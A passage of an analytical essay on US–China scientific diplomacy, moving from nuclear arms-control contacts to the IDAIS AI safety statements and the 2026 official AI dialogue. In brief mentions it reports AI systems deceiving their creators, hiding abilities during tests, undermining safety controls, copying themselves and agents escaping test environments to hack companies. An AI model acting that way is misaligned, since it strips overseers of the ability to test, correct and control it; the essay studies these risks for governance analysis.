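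A Chinese negotiator described similar pressure over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. He told an interviewer for the Wilson Center (2016) that the other nuclear powers had pushed China very hard to support the extension. Beijing agreed after a heated internal debate, when its delegation was already in New York.

### Spies, apologies and a shrinking dialogue

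American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together in the 1990s, partly because their experts had met through the academy's dialogue. In their main project, the American laboratories supplied sensors and computers to demonstrate how China could guard and account for its nuclear material.

In 1999 a select committee of the House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing the designs of several nuclear weapons, including the W-88, the most advanced warhead in the American arsenal. The American government was also investigating Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, though it never charged him with espionage. Beijing denied the thefts and revealed that China had worked out for itself in the 1970s and 1980s how to build neutron bombs and small warheads. Gill and Medeiros found that experts disagreed about what China had taken.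 Congress's accusations still ended the laboratory programme that year, but the academy's quieter talks continued.

In 2017 the quarrel was still limiting nuclear cooperation between the two countries. The Chinese government wanted an American apology for the Cox Report, and a statement that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial", before it would expand that cooperation. Congress refused. Some of the Chinese scientists had presumably taken a political risk by working with Americans, and such a statement would have protected them at home.

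Other meetings took over part of the work. The Track 1.5 China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue had two Chinese hosts, one affiliated with the army and the other with the Foreign Ministry (Santoro 2022, *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*). Hu Side was still taking part in January 2013, when Pacific Forum's participant list (2013) also included a senior colonel from the Academy of Military Science. Wu Riqiang thinks such meetings gave officers of China's missile force the expertise and confidence they would need for official talks.

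But official (Track 1) nuclear talks between the United States and China hardly happened. Zhang (2024) recalls in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* that the two militaries held their first nuclear dialogue in Washington in 2008, and that Beijing then broke it off over American arms sales to Taiwan. According to CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, a US defence agency spent about $5 million on the unofficial (Track 1.5) meetings over 15 years, or roughly $330,000 a year. The agency stopped paying in 2019 because fewer Chinese were taking part and Beijing would not agree to an official dialogue, which the Americans had hoped the meetings would lead to.

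Meanwhile the Chinese arsenal grew. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (dated 2009 online, but from the 1990s), Johnston judged that China could already double or triple its nuclear forces. He thought its decision would depend on its doctrine, its resources, its commitment to arms control and what the United States did. Wu cites estimates that China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. The habits China had acquired in the 1990s, such as attending conferences and signing treaties, did not prevent this growth.

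According to Wu, Beijing has seen arms control mainly as a tool that stronger states use to hold China back. His main example is the test ban, which left the United States with 1,050 tests and China with 45. He wants his government to revise this view and recognize that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding unintended war. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will accept this until they believe that enough of their weapons would survive an American first strike. If he is right, Washington would have to reassure Beijing before scientists could persuade it, and American plans for a national missile shield make that reassurance less likely.

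China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 is consistent with his account. The text published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs blames a "certain country" for undermining strategic stability and warns about missile defence. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) concludes that Beijing cares more about achieving equal deterrence with the United States than about arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* adds that China still refuses to cut its arsenal because the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger.

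Unofficial meetings have resumed slowly since the pandemic, although many people on both sides are reluctant to travel to the other country. In July 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a Track II dialogue on strategic stability. On 28 and 29 July 2026, private experts met outside Beijing at a nuclear security centre that the two governments had built for officials and opened together in 2016. NTI (2026), which helped to organise the meeting, says that strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security.

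### When one side's scientists answer to the state

American scientists struggled for decades to get officials to act on what they reported, a problem that state control solved for the Chinese. Panofsky briefed the State Department and the ambassador in Beijing, but he could never be sure that anyone acted on what he said. When he spoke to the Chinese delegates in October 1988, his remarks reached the head of the weapons programme's science committee the same evening.

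State control also changed what the Americans could learn. When Hu or Zou expressed an opinion, Panofsky could not know whether it was their own, but an opinion that came from above could show him what the government thought. During the October meeting, Chinese delegates said in private that their government had softened its conditions for joining arms-control talks. Until then, it had required the superpowers to make deep cuts first and to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. An independent scientist who said this would only have been guessing. People who reported to Zhu every night were unlikely to say it without permission, so it was probably a signal from officials. Scientists under state control may therefore be better than independent ones at showing each government what the other thinks (step 4 of the chain of influence). The signal still committed Beijing to little,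 because Beijing could deny it, and a government that tells its delegates what to say can also use them to mislead.

The arrangement limited what the Chinese scientists could do at home. Von Hippel and Cochran could lobby Congress, write for newspapers and embarrass the Reagan administration, while Zhu and his colleagues could only advise their superiors in private. The Chinese scientists used much of their influence to get more nuclear tests. That was their job, and the Americans should have expected it, since they had sought out the people responsible for the Chinese bomb.

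In 1986 Deng Xiaoping ended Chinese nuclear tests in the atmosphere, overruling the managers of the weapons programme. His successors overruled the same establishment in 1996 when they signed the comprehensive test ban. Both decisions followed pressure from abroad. The Americans had spent eight years getting to know the weapons scientists, but in 1996 it was the Foreign Ministry that argued successfully for giving way to that pressure.

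## What have Chinese and Western AI researchers agreed about extreme risks?

The Chinese scientists who now meet Western AI researchers mostly teach at universities or run research institutes and publish much of what they agree on, unlike the weapons scientists who met Panofsky in 1988. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by Kimmel, a former American diplomat. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the fullest public record, with five joint statements between October 2023 and April 2026.

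Four scientists founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

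### Five statements

A group of Chinese and Western AI scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains their statement and lists its 19 signatories. They warned that people could easily bypass current models' safety filters, and that these models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control.

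The signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open copies, and to monitor large data centres. They wanted developers to accept outside audits and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed "red lines", but did not say where these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once.

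They drew the lines at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
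4. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the fifth, because a system that hides its abilities during a test will pass it. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed an international audit of each country's rules, and said that countries whose rules fell short should lose access to global markets.

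*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, lists the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the attendees. He presumably took part from abroad, since July 2025 appears to have been his first visit to China, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, as partner. By then several governments had set up AI safety institutes, and the signatories wanted to connect them. They had three proposals, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out:

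- An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting and plans for emergencies.
- Developers would have to make a "safety case" before deploying a powerful model, meaning a reasoned argument that would convince outside scientists the system is safe. Weaker models would need only limited testing.
- Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on verification, so that a state could check a developer's claims and eventually another state's. The methods might include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

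The third proposal is the closest the AI scientists have come to the seismic work of the 1980s, although von Hippel and Velikhov had working instruments, while the Venice group was seeking funding to invent its own.

Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. In one, the research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. In the other, which Gardels (2024) printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they should grow to a third. For a safety case, the first version requires a quantitative analysis, while the second requires a transparent demonstration that the chance of harm is low. One version is presumably a draft, so the signatories may have argued until late about how much funding to ask for.

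In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners. The signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI observes that much of the statement repeated earlier ones, but that those had mostly described the danger as a future one.

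The Shanghai signatories asked for mandatory safety testing, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that states could verify. These red lines would cover actions an AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing ones covered what a system is able to do. Evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but showing in advance that a capable model will never misbehave is much harder, particularly if it can deceive its testers.

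Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

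The London demands were the most practical so far:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds of hacking ability, in law instead of by voluntary promise, above which a model needs testing and perhaps a delayed release.
- Defenders should get such models early so that they can repair the flaws the models find, and other users should have to prove who they are.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, should filter dangerous biology out of the training data.
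- Governments should make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

The signatories wrote that the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate.

### From runaway systems to malicious people

In less than a year, the group's main concern had shifted from AI systems that deceive their makers to criminals and terrorists who use AI. Its emphasis had earlier moved the other way. The Oxford signatories put terrorists before loss of control, but in Beijing three of the five red lines concerned what a system might do for its own ends, and in Shanghai loss of control was the whole subject. The London signatories mentioned it only at the end, as one of the future dangers that the trouble with cyberattacks should warn people about.

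This is partly because the organisers chose a theme for each meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the London theme as stopping large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks. Nothing in the London text suggests that the scientists had stopped worrying about loss of control.

The organisers also had a strong reason to choose that theme. On 7 April 2026, ten days before the meeting, the American company Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the decision in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could now find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system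 and browser. Any government could now see the danger of hacking for itself, while evidence of deception still came largely from experiments.

Politics probably mattered as well, because governments find it easier to share a fear of criminals and terrorists than a fear of each other's AI. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks to score twelve possible topics for official US–China talks on value and feasibility. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, biosecurity controls on models, and the risks from non-state actors were among the highest-scoring topics overall. The respondents were Kimmel's contacts and people they referred, so the poll shows only that support for these topics was common among those who work on such talks. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott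 Bessent, said that official talks with China would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

The uranium sale of the 1990s was based on a similar shared fear of thieves, but cooperating against AI misuse is harder because the criminals would be using models that American and Chinese companies make. A government that took the London statement seriously would have to delay its own companies' products, and the statement's demands on open-weight models would heavily affect Chinese companies, which release many of the best ones. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, accepts that cooperation is needed on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warned in May 2026 that security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as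 threats.

Loss of control may return to the top of the list. By the time Kimmel wrote, shortly before the autumn 2026 summit, AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies.

### The other dialogues

The longest-running dialogue is mainly about a different danger, a war that neither side wants. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held Track II talks on AI and national security. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the two sides met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

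The participants are mostly specialists in security and technology. The head of the American delegation had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration (Brookings, 2025). In a Brookings (2026) interview, one participant said the two countries seem united by anxiety about AI's effect on their national security, including the fear that they could sleepwalk into a conflict.

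The two teams have also worked on vocabulary. At their twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side wrote its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American and Chinese nuclear specialists took about twenty years to publish their own glossary. Kimmel explains that the work is needed because when Beijing calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", it may partly mean protection from foreign technology.

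Tsinghua CISS holds a parallel dialogue with Europeans, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. The participants met four times in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the scenarios they worked through, including one in which a military AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. They traced the danger to poor training data, officers who trust the machine too readily, and the lack of an agreed way for agencies and countries to talk during such an incident. They proposed that militaries deliberately slow some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgement. They also recommended inviting defence officials as observers, which suggests that such officials had little part in the meetings.

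In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, co-hosted a private workshop in Shanghai on a narrower topic, early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its partners included Concordia AI and two Tsinghua centres from China, and two Oxford groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later argued that whether each country gets better at building AI safely matters far more than whether the two agree to do the same things. It recommended that they share warnings and good practice through official talks and, for less sensitive matters, Track II.

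Such exchanges could make accidents less likely even if the two sides did not agree about the danger. But they would do little to slow a race, because a government that learns better testing methods from its rival does not learn whether the rival will slow down.

Other meetings touch on AI among many subjects. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, held talks in Beijing between former officials, academics and company representatives from both countries. The participants reached a written agreement on digital trade and technology, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In August 2026 Chinese officials and American participants, including the Asia Society, held a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue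 explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

After the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Singapore's government called its own conference instead of waiting a year for the next summit (Euronews, 2025). More than 100 experts from eleven countries met there that April, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the problems they agreed scientists should work on to make general-purpose AI safe, including measuring how likely a system is to escape control and building secure facilities for testing models. Rivals can easily accept a list of research topics because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. A second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research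 Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include people from Fudan University and the Chinese company Huawei.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). China backed the second edition, but Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first, declined to do so. Yao, Zhang and Russell advised on the second edition, so all four founders of IDAIS worked on it.

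| Forum | Who attends | Track | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | AI scientists, governance scholars, a few people from companies and state bodies | II, with separate sessions for officials | Extreme AI risks | Five public statements |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Security and technology specialists, former officials | II | AI, national security and accidental conflict | 14 rounds, reports, definitions of terms |
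| Tsinghua–Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Chinese and European experts from think tanks, companies and universities | II | Military AI and escalation | Summary with proposals for reducing risk |
| Carnegie, Concordia AI and partners | Researchers, companies, think tanks, international organisations | II | Early warning and crises | Private workshop |
| National Committee–Green Fund | Former officials, academics, companies | II | Digital economy, semiconductors | Written consensus |
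| Asia Society and Chinese bodies | Chinese officials and think tanks, American participants | 1.5 | Trade, political trust, AI | Third round in August 2026 |
| Singapore conferences | Over 100 researchers in 2025 | Scientific meeting with a government as host | Research on AI safety | Research priorities, 2025 and 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with a panel that governments nominate | Scientific review for governments | Evidence on AI capabilities and risks | Two editions |

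### How specific is the agreement?

The IDAIS signatories agree in some detail on what governments should set up: registers, audits, thresholds and mandatory screening of DNA orders. They have said much less about how to tell when a danger has arrived. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. This is a little unfair because the Beijing statement had listed the risks, but that list is also vague. Its red lines rely mostly on the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", with no number attached to any of them.

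By April 2026 this had become a practical problem. The third red line forbids systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In London the signatories wrote that AI systems gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, meaning people did much better with them than with the internet alone. The fourth line forbids systems that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, and the signatories now described systems able to perform operations that used to take specialists weeks. Some models had at least come close to both lines. Yet the London signatories did not mention the red lines or demand that anyone shut a system down. They may have thought such a demand hopeless, or, without an agreed test, been unable to say whether a model had crossed a line.

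In September 2025 a larger group of public figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Many had signed an earlier statement on red lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, but this time they did not specify the lines.

The English and Chinese versions of these statements don't always match. In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, and in the Chinese version they believe that it will. The English version of the London statement puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like translation errors, but a third difference could cause trouble in a treaty. The English footnote defines non-state actors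 as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese one defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm hired by a government might fit the first definition but not the second.

Some researchers have begun to turn the red lines into tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels and red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and other risks. An accompanying report assessed 18 models against it. This work could give the two sides the shared tests of validity that Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires. The experts at Geneva in 1958 also agreed in general terms that they could detect nuclear explosions, but they disagreed when they had to interpret particular readings. Chinese and Western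 AI scientists have not yet had to decide together whether a particular company's model has crossed a line.

### Who was missing?

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not among them. The signatories closest to these positions are Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who signed twice, and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai and was an adviser to the American company xAI.

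Chinese companies were somewhat better represented among the signatories. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed. IAPS, an American policy institute, writes in *Topics for Track IIs* that it knows of few leaders of Chinese AI companies who have voiced fears about extreme risks.

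No serving military officers signed the statements, although armed forces would be among the first to use AI for cyberattacks. A few signatories worked for state bodies, including two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three times. Their signatures suggest that Beijing did not object to the statements, but none of them could commit Beijing to anything.

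The most serious weakness of the four statements as evidence of scientific agreement is that hardly any signatories doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long argued that fears of AI escaping human control are overblown, and he signed none of them. The organisers had a sensible reason for inviting worried people, since participants who spent three days debating whether the problem exists would not have written the Beijing red lines. But a government can't tell from such a statement how many of its country's other AI scientists agree.

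### Did they already agree before they met?

Chinese and Western AI researchers have largely agreed about extreme risks. In May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, a Beijing scientist who later signed the first three IDAIS statements. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, which shows that company leaders were willing to acknowledge the danger in general terms.

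Seven people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended in Beijing, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). The participants finished the red lines statement on the first day. American physicists who wanted to limit missile defence had much more trouble reaching agreement with their Soviet colleagues.

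The IDAIS statements don't show that the meetings changed any Chinese or Western scientist's mind. Some Chinese experts reached similar views without signing anything. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned at the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

The meetings may have widened the group more than they changed anyone's mind. Hinton joined at the second, the Chinese company executives came in after Oxford, and staff of a Chinese government institute signed in Shanghai. The scientists also had to turn a general fear into demands they could all sign, which is harder than endorsing one sentence. Chinese and Western scientists now have public, written evidence that the other side's leading researchers share their fear. That shared fear is the first step in the chain of influence, although most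 of the signatories already had it before they met.

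## Have the AI dialogues changed what Washington and Beijing do?

On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The IDAIS signatories had been warning about loss of control since 2023, so Xi's remark could be a sign that their warning had reached him.

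Chinese officials were calling for human control of AI before IDAIS existed. In September 2021 a government committee of experts published ethical norms for AI, which included a duty to keep AI under human control at all times. Beijing used the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month in which the IDAIS scientists first met. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, chaired the committee and later signed the IDAIS red lines. So one participant in the dialogues probably did help put the idea into official Chinese language, but he did so through a domestic committee, two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

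### Chinese scientists with official roles

The science ministry set up Xue's committee in 2019. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was also a member, and in July 2023 he addressed the UN Security Council about AI. Andrew Yao's standing comes from his scientific work. He gave up a chair at Princeton in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua, and in June 2024 Xi publicly answered a letter from him. The reply was about training young scientists, so it shows respect for Yao but not that the two have discussed the dangers of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin comes from industry and was a Microsoft executive before he joined Baidu.

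In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that serves as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures. In June, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and two co-authors wrote that a group of prominent scholars had largely built the association themselves, with the government's support, and that its main job was to represent China abroad. It gives foreign scientists an officially approved contact, but it has no power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

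The clearest case of a scientist speaking to China's leaders about AI happened outside the dialogues. On 25 April 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the IDAIS statements, lectured the Politburo at one of its regular study sessions. Xi told the session that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He asked for the same three things in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Party officials vet these lectures in advance, so Zheng's lecture is better evidence of what the leaders were ready to hear than of a scientist changing their minds.

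Some wording from the IDAIS statements later appeared in a Chinese state document. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories asked for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or seek power. That September a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety governance, which listed the risk that future systems might copy themselves, seek external power and try to take control from humans. The overlap is specific and the scientists' statement came first, but the committee could have taken both fears from researchers who had written about them in English for years. The framework also listed them only as risks, while the scientists had asked for a ban.

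On the Chinese side, steps 2 and 3 of the chain of influence are easy to believe, because some of the people who sign the scientists' statements also advise the state. What the international meetings added is much harder to judge, because Xue and Zeng would have been advising their government without them.

### Who speaks to Washington?

No American signatory holds a position like Xue's. Scientists in the United States mostly make their case in public, while companies do so in private. In July 2023, three months before IDAIS began, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, and that the White House knew.

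Former officials provide another route, but they lose much of their access when the government changes. Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, was a senior Pentagon official under Biden, which does little to help him gain access to the Trump administration.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the most important American official in these talks. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026) reports that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses, and that he thought China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. It also reports that he described himself as one of the key people in charge of AI policy and the main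 one for economic relations with China.

Bessent had also said in May that the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors, so he accepts one of the dangers the scientists describe. But he fears China more than he fears that danger, and the scientists' argument requires the opposite. He can also easily dismiss Chinese warnings, since he thinks Beijing issues them because it is losing.

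Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, even though she has reason to stress the talks' influence. Companies, universities and safety organisations have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments make the decisions. In her view, experts at IDAIS and in the Track II talks already discuss many of the technical questions that the governments need to settle, and the main obstacles are political.

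### The nuclear pledge of November 2024

Supporters of unofficial talks can point to one agreement as a possible success. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so each knew the other had accepted it (step 4).

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had dealt with related questions for five years. In December 2020 the heads of the two delegations, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, wrote in the magazine *Noema* about limits on AI-enabled weapons and human control over them. Chinese specialists who reported home from these meetings would have made the subject familiar to officials who seldom discuss nuclear weapons with Americans.

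The pledge, however, was already American policy. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon repeated this in its nuclear policy review that October. Kahl then ran the Pentagon policy office that prepared the review. When he joined the unofficial talks after leaving government, he brought a position that Washington had already adopted. The American scientists who argued against missile defence at Pugwash in 1964 were in a similar situation.

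American officials also pursued the pledge directly. In November 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to promise, at their meeting in California, to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. They agreed only to official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Less than two weeks before the talks, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. Beijing therefore had at least a year to consider the idea through official channels.

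The best argument that the unofficial talks influenced Beijing is the timing of its pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. China suspended official arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, yet four months later it agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing probably accepted the pledge mainly because it was harmless, though familiarity with the subject may have helped Chinese officials see that. Neither government wanted to let a machine launch its missiles, so neither gave anything up. The pledge also leaves each side free to use AI in its early-warning systems or to advise commanders, where a bad output could mislead the human who makes the decision.

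I would give the unofficial talks at most a small part of the credit. The public record shows an unbroken series of official steps from the 2022 American policy to the Lima statement, and neither government has published a document that traces the Chinese decision to a Track II meeting.

### The official record of 2026

No official talks on AI followed the Geneva talks for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries should promote the development and governance of AI together.

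That summit also revived a phrase from the Cold War. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, the two presidents agree to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The scientists of the 1960s had applied "strategic stability" to nuclear weapons alone. Xi now uses it for the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and online fraud. Governments can share a phrase without sharing its original meaning, so the phrase "human control" also needs careful reading.

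In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside their trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent focused on setting up a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 24 September, Xi met Trump at the White House. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that Xi called for continued talks on the risks and benefits of AI and joint action against its misuse, and that Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity.

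The two governments then published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which he uses for AI of every kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, though it could include superintelligence in the scientists' sense. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government continued to use "AI".

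| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Human control, after the Shenzhen meeting | Humans must take part in major military actions | AI must always stay under human control |

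On 28 September Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's approval of the new arrangement.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and to set up a direct channel for quickly warning each other of serious incidents involving their own models. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Lawder and Freifeld, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,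 2026).

Bessent's proposal to exchange good practices for testing models before release is the closest that official American policy towards China has come to the IDAIS statements. But the scientists wanted governments to require such testing, and an exchange of practices does not oblige any government to delay a model.

Bessent also said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons.

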